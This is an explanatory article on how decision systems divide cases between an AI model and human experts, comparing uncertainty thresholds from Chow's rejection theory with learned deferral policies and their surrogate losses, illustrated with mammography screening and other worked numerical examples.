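# Uncertainty thresholds and learned deferral policies for referring cases from AI to human experts

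## What is a referral rule, and how do the two kinds differ?

A referral rule is the part of a decision-making system that assigns each case to either a machine learning model or a human expert, which then decides it. *Human-AI Teaming Through the Lens of Calibration* (Nalisnick, Qian and colleagues, 2026) notes that content moderation often works this way, with a model catching the obviously prohibited posts and human moderators judging the ambiguous ones. Researchers have proposed the same division for medical images, with a model deciding the clear scans and doctors reading the rest. Research papers call referral "deferral" and the rule a "rejector".

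The two main kinds of referral rule are threshold rules and learned deferral policies. A threshold rule refers a case when the model's uncertainty is above a fixed value, regardless of what is known about the expert. Designers fit a learned deferral policy to data that include the expert's past decisions, so it can also reflect how well the expert is likely to do. Thresholds are much the older idea, and their statistical theory goes back to C. K. Chow in the 1950s. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced the name "learning to defer" in *Predict Responsibly* (2017), where they objected that a model's uncertainty about a case is a poor reason to refer it to someone who would do worse.

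Dividing cases between a model and experts can reduce errors even where the model beats the experts on average. In *The Algorithmic Automation Problem*, Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2019) studied photographs of the retina that doctors use to diagnose diabetic eye disease. Doctors had an error rate of roughly 5.5% and the algorithm 4%, but the best division of images between them lowered the rate to about 3.5%. The algorithm made no errors on some 40% of the images, but its error rate was far above its average on a small set. Part of the gain came from having more than one doctor look at each hard image, which was possible because automating the easy ones freed doctors' time.

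### One mammogram through the system

Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, simulated referral on records from the German national screening programme. There, two radiologists read each mammogram independently, and a consensus conference resolves disagreements. In the simulation, a model assessed mammograms ahead of one of the two radiologists.

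The model takes the four images of a screening exam and returns a score between 0 and 1 for the likelihood of cancer. The rule has two cut-offs, set here at 0.1 and 0.9 for illustration. An exam that scores 0.03 counts as normal and one that scores 0.96 counts as suspicious, and in the simulation both results are final. An exam that scores 0.60 goes to the radiologist, who reads it without seeing the model's score. If she calls it normal, the system's answer is "normal", even though the score was closer to the suspicious cut-off.

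Suppose there are 1,000 exams, 20 of them from women with cancer (these figures are also invented). The model decides 600 and gets 594 right. The radiologist decides the other 400 and gets 360 right. Coverage, the share of cases the model decides itself, is 60%, and the referral rate is 40%. System accuracy is the share of all cases decided correctly, whether by the model or the radiologist, which here is 954 out of 1,000, or 95.4%.

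Accuracy is a treacherous measure when disease is rare. A system that called all 1,000 women healthy would score 98% and find no cancer. Screening studies therefore report two figures. Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the system calls positive, and specificity is the share of healthy cases that it calls negative. If the system above catches 18 of the 20 cancers, its sensitivity is 90%; it must then have cleared 936 of the 980 healthy women, a specificity of 95.5%. For comparison, single radiologists in the data of Leibig and colleagues reached 87.2% and 93.4% at two screening sites that had played no part in developing the model. (That sensitivity is relative to double reading, since the data contained only cancers that screening had found.)

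The sensitivity of a model working alone depends on its operating point, the score above which it calls a case positive, which someone has to choose. A lower operating point catches more cancers but also recalls more healthy women, and *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* lists anxiety and unnecessary invasive procedures among the harms of false alarms. Leibig and colleagues chose an operating point that matched the radiologists' sensitivity on a separate set of validation exams. With that operating point, the model alone had a sensitivity of 84.6% and a specificity of 91.3% at the two outside sites.

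### Confidence and uncertainty

Confidence is the probability the model assigns to its top answer. A score of 0.03 for cancer means "healthy" with confidence 0.97, and a score of 0.60 means "cancer" with confidence 0.60. With cut-offs of 0.1 and 0.9, the rule above refers every exam with confidence below 0.9. Designers can also place the cut-offs unevenly, for instance because a missed cancer is worse than a false alarm.

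A model is calibrated when its confidence matches how often it is right, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. If only 65 of 100 such answers are right, the model is overconfident. How much this matters depends on the referral rule. A rule that refers the 40% of cases where the model is least confident only needs the model to rank cases correctly by how likely it is to be right, which an overconfident model may still do. A rule that compares the model's chance of being right with the expert's needs both probabilities to be calibrated.

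Calibration is also a weaker requirement than it sounds. Nalisnick and colleagues define it relative to a grouping of cases, where the stated probability must equal the actual frequency within each group. With only one group, a model that gave every woman in the example a cancer score of 0.02 would be perfectly calibrated but useless for choosing whom to refer. Finer groups make the standard stricter, and at the limit the model must give the true probability for every case.

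The simplest measure of a model's uncertainty is one minus its top probability. Entropy uses the whole spread of probabilities. If a model gives three diagnoses probabilities of 50%, 50% and 0%, and another gives them 50%, 25% and 25%, the top probability is the same, but the entropy is 1 bit for the first and 1.5 bits for the second. With only two possible answers, both measures rank cases in the same order. Another way to measure uncertainty is to run several versions of a network and see how much they disagree. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, mention one such technique, Monte Carlo dropout, which switches off random parts of the network on each run.

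Disagreement between versions of the network helps separate two sources of doubt. If every version gives a mammogram 0.5, the image is probably ambiguous, and more training images of the same kind would not help. If half the versions give 0.1 and half give 0.9, the average is still 0.5, but it is more likely that the network has seen too few cases like this one. This matters for referral because a radiologist may do no better than the model on an ambiguous image, but may be familiar with a case that is rare in the training data.

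### From thresholds to trained policies

Two cases show how the two kinds of rule differ. On case A, the model's confidence is 0.70 and the expert would be right with probability 0.60. On case B, the figures are 0.85 and 0.95. A threshold rule that refers everything below 0.80 sends A to the expert and keeps B, for an expected accuracy of 72.5% over the pair. Keeping A and referring B would give 82.5%. The threshold rule doesn't account for the advantage of referral, which is the expert's probability of being right on a case minus the model's. This advantage is −0.10 for A and +0.10 for B.

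Madras and colleagues imagine a model that detects melanoma but is bad at detecting a rare unpigmented form, so it passes those cases to a doctor. If the doctor is even worse at detecting that form, the model should answer despite its uncertainty.

The literature contains three levels of response to this problem, and it helps to keep them apart.

*Human-AI Collaboration in Decision-Making* (2022) describes deferral based on model confidence as the simplest way to assign cases. This rule applies a threshold to the model's uncertainty alone, so it needs no data about the expert. Raghu and colleagues started with a version of this heuristic, measuring uncertainty as *m*(1 − *m*) for a model output *m* between 0 and 1. This measure is largest at *m* = 0.5.

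A comparison rule goes further by estimating two things separately for each case, how likely the model is to be wrong and how likely the expert is to be wrong. Raghu and colleagues trained additional predictors for this purpose and ranked cases by the human's expected error minus the algorithm's; the cases with the largest difference went to the algorithm. Mozannar and Sontag showed that, where every error counts the same and referral costs nothing extra, the most accurate possible system refers case *x* exactly when

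P(expert is right | *x*) ≥ max over *y* of P(*y* | *x*),

that is, when the expert's chance of being right is at least as high as that of the best available answer from the model. With good enough estimates of both sides, a comparison rule is therefore as accurate as any rule can be.

Joint training matters because real models have limited capacity, and a classifier trained alone uses that capacity without regard to the expert. Mozannar and Sontag give an example with two groups of patients and a classifier that can only draw a straight line. The expert is perfect on the larger group, which no straight line can separate. A classifier trained alone is fitted to both groups and is likely to separate neither. If it is trained together with the referral rule, it can leave the larger group to the expert and fit the smaller one well. However, Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Who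 Should Predict?* that such a classifier may have a high error rate on the cases it would refer. A hospital could not safely rely on it alone when no radiologist was available.

Another type of rule, between the plain threshold and the comparison rule, is fitted to the expert's past decisions but uses only the model's score. Madras and colleagues did this by learning two cut-offs for an already trained classifier. CoDoC, a system that Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023) describe in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, also uses the score without the images. Such a rule can account for clinicians tending to do better than the model on scores between, say, 0.2 and 0.7. But it cannot treat two mammograms with the same score differently, even if one of them shows dense tissue that this radiologist often misreads. These rules are not always clearly distinct from plain thresholds. Leibig and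 colleagues chose their cut-offs by checking the sensitivity and specificity of model and radiologists combined on the validation exams, so what looks like a pure uncertainty rule uses some information about the radiologists.

Published terminology obscures these differences. *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers* (2022) uses "confidence-based" both for methods that look only at the classifier and for the comparison that Raghu and colleagues made. *Improving Learning-to-Defer Algorithms Through Fine-Tuning* (2021) also applies the word to that comparison. In *Learning to Partially Defer for Sequences*, Rayan and Tewari (2025) divide the field into "confidence-based" and "model-based" methods, and a comparison of separate estimates does not clearly fit either group. They also describe learning to defer as letting a model defer when it is uncertain, which is closer to describing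 a threshold. A report that "confidence-based" deferral did badly may therefore be about a rule that ignored the expert, or about one that modelled the expert and trained the classifier separately. Collecting expert decisions would help only in the first case. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues avoid the confusion in their benchmark by testing the plain threshold, the comparison rule and several jointly trained policies as separate methods.

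### Referral and advice

In a referral system, either the AI system or a human expert decides each case alone. In the more familiar arrangement, a person decides every case and the AI system offers an opinion. Nalisnick and colleagues call the first workflow delegation and the second assistance. They add a third, combination, in which a formula merges the human's answer with the model's. Of the three, only delegation reduces the number of cases the expert has to handle.

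When an AI gives advice, the result depends on how people use it. Mozannar, Lang and colleagues cite earlier findings that people rely too heavily on an AI second opinion when it is wrong, and that the pair rarely outperforms the better of its two members. They present deferral as a way to avoid these problems. *Should I stay or should I show?* (Giacchetta, Bogani and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that resembles a referral rule, except that the human always makes the decision and the policy chooses only whether to show supporting information, such as a model's prediction. The policy estimates how much seeing the information would reduce the human's expected error, and this estimate can be negative. In two user studies, the policy did as well as or better than letting participants choose when to see the information, depending on the task. People can also rely too little on advice. The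 analysis suggested that participants followed a prediction less readily when it was shown unasked than when they had requested it.

A system tested as a referral system can end up only giving advice in the clinic. Leibig and colleagues assumed in their simulation that radiologists would accept every confident answer from the model. In practice, they write, radiologists would keep the final say. In their description, a confident "normal" would appear as a prefilled report, and a confident "suspicious" would appear as a warning if the radiologist had found nothing worrying. Their figures therefore describe pure referral, and a hospital's results would depend on how often its radiologists overruled the model and how often they were right to do so.

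### What the choice turns on

Suppose an expert is right 90% of the time on every kind of case. The comparison rule then just checks whether the model's confidence is above or below 0.90, which makes it a threshold rule. A learned policy can improve on a threshold only if the expert's accuracy varies from case to case.

The variation must also be predictable from what the system can observe. Nalisnick and colleagues show that a referral rule has to be calibrated finely enough to identify the cases on which each party is better, and that this is unattainable when the expert relies on information hidden from the system. Yet hidden information, such as a conversation with the patient, is often why the expert can beat the model. Learning the pattern also requires a tuning set of cases with the model's score, the expert's decision and the true outcome, which Mozannar, Lang and colleagues note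 is expensive to collect. If a radiologist misses more cancers in dense breasts, a policy with enough past readings can learn to keep more of those cases for the model, because density is visible in the images. If she misses more at the end of a long shift, the images don't show it, and the policy can learn the pattern only if someone has recorded the time of each reading.

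## When is an uncertainty threshold the best possible rule?

The argument for using a threshold when the expert is equally accurate on every case goes back to machines that read printed characters. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) studied machines that misread characters because the print had deteriorated or the device was noisy. Such a machine could name a character or reject it. Chow assigned weights to errors, rejections and correct readings and looked for the system with the lowest expected cost. Rejected items typically go to a more careful procedure, for example classification by hand (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000, *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability*). Rejection is therefore a kind of referral, but its cost doesn't depend on how well the person does.

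### Chow's rule

Let an error cost 1, a correct answer 0 and a referral *d*. On a given case, let *p* be the probability of the most likely class. If the model gives that class as its answer, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so answering costs 1 − *p* on average, and any other answer would cost at least as much. Referring costs *d*. The cheaper choice is to refer exactly when

1 − *p* > *d*.

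The total expected cost is the sum of the expected costs of the individual cases, so choosing the option with the lower expected cost on every case minimizes the total. With *d* = 0.1, the rule refers every case on which the model's confidence is below 0.9. With two classes and *d* at 0.5 or above, it refers no cases, because the top probability is always at least 0.5. *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound* (Hellman and Raviv, 1970) states the rule for two classes, with a threshold of at least 0.5 that depends on the relative costs of error and rejection.

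A hospital may find it hard to say how bad a referral is compared with a misdiagnosis. Chow's 1957 paper already offered an alternative, minimising the error rate for a given rejection rate. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2023) prove in *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* that three versions of the problem lead to the same form of rule. The designer can set a penalty for each referral, maximise coverage (the share of cases the model decides) while capping the average loss on those cases, or minimise that average loss while keeping coverage at or above a set minimum. In each version, the best rule refers the cases whose expected loss is above a cut-off, and only the way of finding the cut-off differs. If many cases fall exactly on the cut-off, the rule may have to refer a random fraction of them.

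### Adding the expert

Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2023), in *Principled Approaches for Learning to Defer with Multiple Experts*, object that a constant referral cost leaves out the quality of the expert. One cost they propose is a charge when the expert is wrong plus a fixed fee. If an expert's error costs as much as a model's error, the expected cost of referring case *x* is

*d*(*x*) = P(expert is wrong | *x*) + fee.

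When the expert's error rate is the same on every case, *d*(*x*) is a single number and Chow's proof applies unchanged. If the expert errs on 10% of cases and the fee for the expert's time is 0.02, then *d* = 0.12, and the best rule refers every case with confidence below 0.88. A fee of 0.02 means the hospital is willing to make up to 50 referrals to prevent one error. Jitkrittum, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *When Does Confidence-Based Cascade Deferral Suffice?*, point out that the classical theory of rejection is the special case in which whoever receives the referral is always right, so *d* equals the fee.

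Four invented cases show how much an uncertainty threshold relies on the expert being equally accurate on every case. The table gives the probability of a correct decision on each case, and there is no fee for referral.

| Case | Model | Constant expert | Varying expert | Advantage of referral to the varying expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.97 | −0.01 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.99 | +0.14 |
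| 3 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.72 | +0.02 |
| 4 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.50 | −0.05 |

With the constant expert, the best rule refers every case below 0.90, namely the last three. This gives a mean accuracy of 0.92, compared with 0.77 for the model alone and 0.90 for the expert alone.

With the varying expert, the same rule gives an accuracy of 0.7975, while referring only cases 2 and 3 gives 0.81. Moving the threshold doesn't help, because a threshold refers the case the model is least confident about first. Here that is case 4, where the expert is worse than the model. Referring case 4 alone lowers accuracy from 0.77 to 0.7575, adding case 3 brings it to 0.7625, and referring all four gives 0.795. The gap between the best threshold and the best rule widens if the expert has time for only one case.

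Jitkrittum and colleagues also derive the loss from each wrong referral decision, which is the difference between the expected costs of the two options. In the example, the threshold rule makes one wrong decision, on case 4, where the difference is 0.05. Averaged over the four cases, this is 0.0125, the difference between 0.7975 and 0.81. A threshold can therefore make many wrong decisions and still be close to optimal, if they fall on cases where the model and the expert are about equally good.

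### How much the expert may vary

A threshold can be optimal even if the expert's accuracy varies. Suppose an expert finds the same cases hard as the model does, and her accuracy is 0.60 + 0.35*p* when the model's confidence is *p*. She is right about 79% of the time when the model's confidence is 0.55, and about 94% of the time when it is 0.98. The advantage of referral is 0.60 − 0.65*p*, which is positive below a confidence of about 0.92 and negative above it, so a threshold at that point refers exactly the cases that should be referred.

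In general, a threshold is optimal if the advantage of referral, less the fee, changes sign only once as confidence rises, from positive to negative. The varying expert in the table breaks this condition because, from the least to the most confident case, the advantage is negative, positive, positive and negative again.

This condition depends on the fee. Without case 4, a threshold would be optimal for the varying expert, since cases 2 and 3 should be referred and both have lower confidence than case 1. But with a fee of 0.05, only case 2 is still worth referring, so a threshold again gets one of the two wrong. Jitkrittum and colleagues give a stricter condition under which a threshold is optimal at every fee and every referral rate. Ranking the cases by the model's accuracy must give the same order as ranking them by the model's accuracy minus the expert's. An expert with constant accuracy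 satisfies this, and so does the expert with accuracy 0.60 + 0.35*p*. The condition fails if the model is equally accurate on two mammograms but the expert is more accurate on one of them.

Their paper is about cascades, in which a small model passes some of its cases to a larger one to save computing time. Engineers usually choose which cases to pass on with a threshold on the small model's confidence, and this works well even though it ignores the larger model's errors. To find out when it stops working, the researchers used ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They trained the small model on all the classes, and the larger one on all the dog pictures and a varying share of the others. When the larger model had been trained on everything, comparing the two models' confidence improved little on the threshold. When it had been trained on only 4% or 2% of the other pictures,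 it became a dog specialist. The threshold rule still sent it pictures of other things whenever the small model had low confidence, and comparing both models' confidence gave clearly higher accuracy. That comparison requires running the larger model on every image, so it shows how much accuracy could be gained but isn't a practical way to save computing.

A second experiment tested images that both models classify poorly. The researchers created these by giving random labels to the training images of 10 or 25 of the 100 classes in CIFAR-100, another image collection. A threshold rule still referred the uncertain images, which wasted referrals, while rules trained on the errors of both models learned to leave them with the small model. A similar case in medicine is an ambiguous scan, which a doctor may read no better than the model does.

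The theory applies unchanged to human experts, because the proofs use only the probability that the second decision-maker is right. Thresholds have worked well in cascades, but this is weaker evidence that they will work well with radiologists. When two networks are trained on the same images, many of the same images are probably hard for both, and the larger network is usually at least as good throughout, which favours a threshold. A radiologist is trained differently and may have earlier scans or a medical history, so her strengths are less likely to follow the model's confidence. The condition is also harder to check for her, because developers can run a second model on thousands of images cheaply, while her readings are expensive.

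Jitkrittum and colleagues note that when the second model's errors are hard to predict, a trained rule can do little better than assume an average error rate, which makes it equivalent to a threshold. A trained rule can also do worse than a threshold. In one version of the dog experiment, the larger model was trained on 8% of the other pictures, which made its advantage harder to predict. A trained rule fitted its training data well but failed on new images, even though its network had only two small hidden layers.

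### Errors in the model's probabilities

Chow's proof assumes that *p* is the true probability of the top class, but a real model only estimates it. The rule can still be optimal with inexact estimates because, as *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) explains, it depends only on which side of the threshold a probability lies. If a referral incurs a loss of 0.2, the threshold is 0.8, so the AI decides both a case with a probability of 0.88 and one with 0.96. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) therefore overstates the requirement when it concludes that the optimal rule is out of reach in practice because it requires exact knowledge of the probabilities. Franc and colleagues prove that ranking the cases correctly by expected loss is enough, since the designer can then find the cut-off from data.

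An overconfident model that ranks cases correctly therefore only needs a different threshold. Suppose it is right 85% of the time when its reported confidence is 95%, and 90% of the time when its reported confidence is 98%. A designer who wants to refer cases where the model is less than 90% accurate can set the threshold at 98%. She needs past cases with known outcomes to find this threshold, but all she needs to know about the expert is his average accuracy.

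Errors that change the order of cases do more damage. Fumera and colleagues illustrate this with two classes whose measurements follow overlapping bell curves. Where the curves overlap, their hypothetical model overestimates the probability of one class and underestimates that of the other. The system then accepts some answers of the first class that it should reject, and rejects some answers of the second class that it should accept. Raising the threshold corrects the first mistake but makes the second worse, so no single threshold gives the right result.

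In a hypothetical medical example, when a model calls a skin lesion benign with a reported confidence of 0.92, it is right 85% of the time. When it calls one malignant with a reported confidence of 0.85, it is right 92% of the time. If an expert is right on 90% of cases and charges no fee, the best rule refers the benign answer and keeps the malignant one. No single confidence threshold can do this, because the malignant answer has the lower reported confidence and is referred whenever the benign one is.

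Fumera and colleagues propose a separate threshold for each class the model can predict. In the example, a threshold of 0.95 for "benign" and 0.80 for "malignant" solves the problem. They prove that for any rejection rate, some set of class-specific thresholds is at least as accurate as Chow's single threshold. This doesn't ensure any improvement, because equal thresholds reproduce Chow's rule. The gain depends on how much the model's errors differ between classes.

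The algorithm for choosing the thresholds starts with values so low that the system rejects nothing. It then tries raising each threshold in small steps and keeps the change that brings the largest gain in accuracy per additional rejection. It repeats this until any further improvement would exceed the permitted rejection rate. It doesn't always find the best combination of thresholds.

The researchers tested it on 10,944 pixels from satellite-style optical and radar images of farmland near Feltwell in England, which showed sugar beets, stubble, bare soil, potatoes or carrots. They tried two classifiers, one based on the nearest known examples and one a small neural network. With both classifiers, class-specific thresholds gave higher accuracy than a single threshold at rejection rates up to 20%. However, the researchers set the thresholds for both rules on the same test pixels they used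 to compare them. Five thresholds can fit chance patterns in a test set more closely than one can, so the measured gain is probably too large. The experiment also did not test what happens when rejected pixels go to an expert who can make mistakes.

Class-specific thresholds correct only errors that vary with the model's answer. If a model is overconfident when it calls lesions on dark skin benign and underconfident when it calls lesions on light skin benign, a single threshold for "benign" still refers too few of the first group and too many of the second. Another approach is to reduce the errors themselves by combining models. Roli (2001), in *Error rejection in linearly combined multiple classifiers*, calculated how far a weighted combination of classifiers improves the trade-off between errors and rejections, assuming the classifiers' errors are independent.

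### Unequal costs and the band of scores

In a two-class screening task, a threshold on uncertainty is a band of scores. Let *s* be the probability of cancer. The model's confidence is *s* if it answers "cancer" and 1 − *s* if it answers "healthy". Its confidence is below 1 − *d* exactly when

*d* < *s* < 1 − *d*.

With *d* = 0.1, the rule refers mammograms with scores between 0.1 and 0.9, the same cut-offs as in the earlier example. The middle of this band, 0.5, is also the best operating point when a missed cancer and a false alarm are equally bad.

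In screening, a missed cancer is usually the worse error. Franc and colleagues give the rule for any set of costs, which is to refer a case when the expected cost of the model's best answer exceeds the cost of referral. Let a missed cancer cost *M* and a false alarm *A*. Answering "healthy" then costs *Ms* on average and answering "cancer" costs *A*(1 − *s*). If the model had to decide every case itself, the best operating point would be the score at which these two costs are equal, *s* = *A*/(*A* + *M*). With referral available at cost *d*, both answers are too expensive when

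*d*/*M* < *s* < 1 − *d*/*A*.

Whenever this band exists, it contains the operating point, where the model's best answer has its highest expected cost. If *M* = 10, *A* = 1 and *d* = 0.1, the operating point is about 0.09 and the band runs from 0.01 to 0.90. A mammogram with a score of 0.03 goes to the radiologist, although the model is 97% confident that the woman is healthy, because a 3% risk of an error that costs 10 has an expected cost of 0.3, which is more than *d*. A mammogram with a score of 0.92 stays with the model, although the model is only 92% confident, because the expected cost of a false alarm is 0.08, which is less than *d*. A single confidence threshold cannot produce both decisions, but a single threshold on expected cost can, as can two cut-offs on the score. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (2011) also derives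 two rejection thresholds from unequal costs.

Tortorella (2000), in *An Optimal Reject Rule for Binary Classifiers*, found a way to set the two cut-offs without assuming that the score is a true probability. His method uses the ROC curve, which plots the share of diseased cases that a model catches against its rate of false alarms as the cut-off varies. The costs and the frequency of the disease determine the slopes of two lines, and the points where these lines touch the outer edge of the curve give the cut-offs. *On optimal reject rules and ROC curves* (2005) connects this method with a generalised form of Chow's rule.

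Tortorella tried the method on records of 768 women of Pima heritage, of whom 268 had diabetes. He trained a small neural network on 80% of the records and used part of the rest to draw the ROC curve and the remainder for testing. He fixed the value of a referral at −12.5 and tried seven combinations of values for correct and wrong answers. In four of them, an immediate answer was worth more than −12.5 even for the patients whose diagnosis was most uncertain, so the method produced no referral band and the best rule referred nobody.

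When a missed case was worth −100 and a false alarm −50, the method referred scores between 0.20 and 0.25, and the average value per test patient rose from 9.2 to 16.1. When they were worth −400 and −200, it referred scores between 0.10 and 0.90. This wider band included 70% of the women with diabetes and 57% of the healthy ones, and the average value rose from −40.0 to −26.1. With so few test patients, these figures mainly illustrate how the band widens as the penalties for errors increase. They also assume that a referral carries the same penalty whoever receives it.

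A real radiologist's expected loss depends on the model's score even if her sensitivity and specificity don't. If the individual radiologists in the German screening data kept the same sensitivity and specificity at every score, their accuracy would be 93.4% on women who almost certainly have no cancer and 87.2% on women who almost certainly do. The expected loss from referral would then change linearly with the score, and referral would have a lower expected loss than the model's best answer only within a single band around the operating point. If both kinds of error count equally and referral carries no fee, that band runs from 0.07 to 0.88.

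If a missed cancer is ten times as harmful as a false alarm, the referral band runs from about 0.008 to 0.42. The upper cut-off is low because the radiologist misses about one cancer in eight. For a woman with a 50% chance of cancer, referral would cause more expected harm through missed cancers than it would prevent through fewer false alarms, so it is better to recall her directly. This assumes that the radiologist catches the same share of cancers at every score. If cancers with low model scores are also harder for the radiologist to see, referral helps less at that end, and the lower cut-off should be higher.

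## How is a deferral policy learned?

If the advantage of referral changes sign more than once as the model's confidence rises, no single confidence threshold separates the cases worth referring from the rest. The designer then has to learn from past decisions which cases to refer. Each past case includes its features *x* (such as the images from a screening exam), its true label *y* and the expert's decision *m*. Training on these data produces a classifier *h*, which outputs *h*(*x*), and a referral rule *r*, which sends the case to the expert if *r*(*x*) = 1 and leaves it with the model if *r*(*x*) = 0.

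### The system loss and the best rule

Mozannar and Sontag judge *h* and *r* together, by the errors of the whole system. If every error costs 1, the system loss is

*L*(*h*, *r*) = E[ 1{*h*(*x*) ≠ *y*} · 1{*r*(*x*) = 0} + 1{*m* ≠ *y*} · 1{*r*(*x*) = 1} ],

where 1{…} equals 1 if the statement in braces is true and 0 if it is false, and E is the average over all cases. The model's errors count only on cases it keeps, and the expert's only on cases she receives, so this loss is one minus system accuracy.

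As with Chow's rule, the best choice can be made separately for each case. Keeping case *x* leads to an error with probability 1 − max P(*y* | *x*), and referring it does so with probability 1 − P(*m* = *y* | *x*). The best rule therefore refers the case when P(*m* = *y* | *x*) ≥ max P(*y* | *x*). A comparison rule estimates whether this condition holds.

The model's best answer doesn't depend on the expert. If a classifier's predicted probabilities were the true ones, adapting it to the expert would not improve its answers.

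Nalisnick and colleagues explain that an expert can beat a classifier that outputs the true probabilities only by having information the classifier lacks. Suppose two diagnoses have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 given the image, and a doctor who sees only the image picks the likelier one 80% of the time. She is right with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62. However she divides her answers, her accuracy is a weighted average of 0.7 and 0.3, so it can't exceed 0.7. Real classifiers only approximate the true probabilities, so an expert with the same information may do better.

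### Why training needs a surrogate loss

Training a neural network means changing its weights in small steps, each in a direction that lowers the loss. The system loss has no such direction because it counts errors, so it changes only in jumps. Suppose a network scores a wrong class at 0.50 and "refer" at 0.30 on a case the expert would get right. Raising the "refer" score to 0.31 moves the network towards the correct decision, but the network still keeps the case, so the loss stays the same. The system loss is also non-convex, so an algorithm can settle at a point that is better than its neighbours but far from the best one. Integer programming can find the exact minimum, but only for problems of moderate size.

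Designers minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth objective that stands in for the error count. A surrogate loss is consistent if minimising it, with unlimited data and a flexible enough model, gives the best possible rule. Consistency does not guarantee a good rule when the network is small or there are only a few thousand cases, and some consistent losses have performed poorly under those conditions.

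### The mixture-of-experts loss

The objective that Madras and colleagues proposed treats referral as a coin toss. Let ρ(*x*) be the probability that the system refers case *x*. The loss on that case is

(1 − ρ(*x*)) · (model's loss) + ρ(*x*) · (expert's loss).

The model's loss and the human expert's loss are both log losses, meaning minus the logarithm of the probability that each gave to the true label. The model and the human form a "mixture of experts", a set of predictors with a mechanism for choosing between them, but training can change the model and not the human. If the human's loss is the same on every case, the objective reduces to rejection with a constant cost, the setting of Chow's rule.

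During training, the algorithm tosses the coin once for each case and uses a smooth approximation of the toss, so that it can adjust ρ in small steps. In use, the system refers every case with ρ above 0.5. Madras and colleagues found it helpful to stop the referral part from influencing the classifier, so that the classifier remains a good predictor on its own. But Mozannar and Sontag point out that this also prevents the classifier from adapting to the expert. The loss also requires a probability from the expert, whereas medical records usually contain only the expert's decision.

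Mozannar and Sontag extended the mixture loss to any number of classes, replaced the expert's log loss with a count of her errors, and proved that the result is not consistent. The inconsistency arises because the new loss compares the model's log loss with the expert's error rate, which are on different scales. Suppose the model is right with probability 0.9 on a two-class case, and the expert with probability 0.8. The model should keep the case. But even when it reports the true probabilities, its expected log loss is −0.9 log 0.9 − 0.1 log 0.1, or about 0.33 with natural logarithms. The expert's expected error is 0.20, so minimising the mixture loss refers the case to the expert, who is twice as likely to be wrong.

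In practice they saw the opposite failure. They tested their own implementation of the method, with log losses for both the model and the expert, on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The simulated expert classified some of the classes perfectly and guessed on the others. The network memorised the training images, so its loss on them fell towards zero while the expert's loss stayed the same. This made the model look like the better choice on every image, and the system almost never referred an image to an expert who knew fewer than eight classes. One remedy they suggest is to train the classifier and the referral rule on different data, so that the rule is based on how the classifier performs on images it hasn't memorised.

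### "Refer" as an extra class

Mozannar and Sontag also proposed the first consistent surrogate loss for learning to defer with more than two classes. They give the network one output for each class and an additional output for "refer". A softmax function converts the network's raw scores into positive outputs *p* that sum to 1. The system refers a case when "refer" has the highest output, and otherwise gives the class with the highest output as its answer. The loss on one case is

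−log *p*(*y*) − 1{*m* = *y*} · log *p*(refer).

The term −log *p*(*y*) is the cross-entropy loss that ordinary classifiers minimise, and it is small when the output for the true class is high. The term with *p*(refer) applies only if the expert was right, and it is small when the output for "refer" is high.

Suppose the network gives 0.5 to the true class, 0.3 to "refer" and 0.2 to a wrong class. If the expert was wrong, the loss is −log 0.5, or about 0.69. If she was right, it is −log 0.5 − log 0.3, or about 1.90. Training depends on how the loss changes as the outputs change, so the higher loss doesn't mean that a correct expert is bad for the system. If the expert was wrong, the loss falls fastest when the score for the true class rises and the other two fall. If she was right, it falls fastest when the score for "refer" rises, the score for the wrong class falls and the score for the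 true class stays the same.

On a group of cases that look alike, the expert is right on some and wrong on others. The average loss over such cases is

−Σ P(*y* | *x*) log *p*(*y*) − P(*m* = *y* | *x*) log *p*(refer),

where the sum runs over all the classes. A sum of this form is smallest when each output is proportional to the probability in front of its logarithm. Those probabilities add up to 1 + P(*m* = *y* | *x*), so at the optimum

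*p*(*y*) = P(*y* | *x*) / (1 + P(*m* = *y* | *x*)) and *p*(refer) = P(*m* = *y* | *x*) / (1 + P(*m* = *y* | *x*)).

If the most likely class has a probability of 0.7 and the expert is right with probability 0.9, the outputs are 0.7/1.9 = 0.37 for that class and 0.9/1.9 = 0.47 for "refer", so the system refers the case. If the expert is right with probability 0.6, the outputs are 0.44 and 0.38, and the system classifies the case itself. The loss is consistent because the outputs for a case are all divided by the same number, which keeps them in the same order as the underlying probabilities.

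Mao and colleagues derive the same loss directly from the system loss. The derivation treats the system's choice as a single answer, either a class or "refer". If the expert was wrong, the system errs unless its answer is the true class. If the expert was right, both the true class and "refer" are acceptable. The number of errors is then 1{answer ≠ *y*} + 1{answer ≠ refer} − 1, which is 0 for either acceptable answer and 1 for a wrong class. Replacing each indicator with the corresponding log loss and dropping the constant gives the loss of Mozannar and Sontag.

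Their derivation also gives a guarantee for imperfect training. Suppose the chosen type of model can reach the lowest surrogate loss possible for any model. If training ends within ε of that minimum, the system's error rate is within 2√2 · √ε of the best possible. With ε = 0.0001, this bound is just under 3 percentage points. For models that are too simple to reach the minimum, the bound has an additional term that more data cannot remove.

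### Estimates of expert accuracy above 100%

The formula for *p*(refer) also gives an estimate of the expert's accuracy. Solving it for P(*m* = *y* | *x*) gives *p*(refer) / (1 − *p*(refer)), which recovers 0.9 from an output of 0.47. But softmax allows any output between 0 and 1, and outputs above 0.5 give impossible accuracies above 100%, such as 150% for an output of 0.6.

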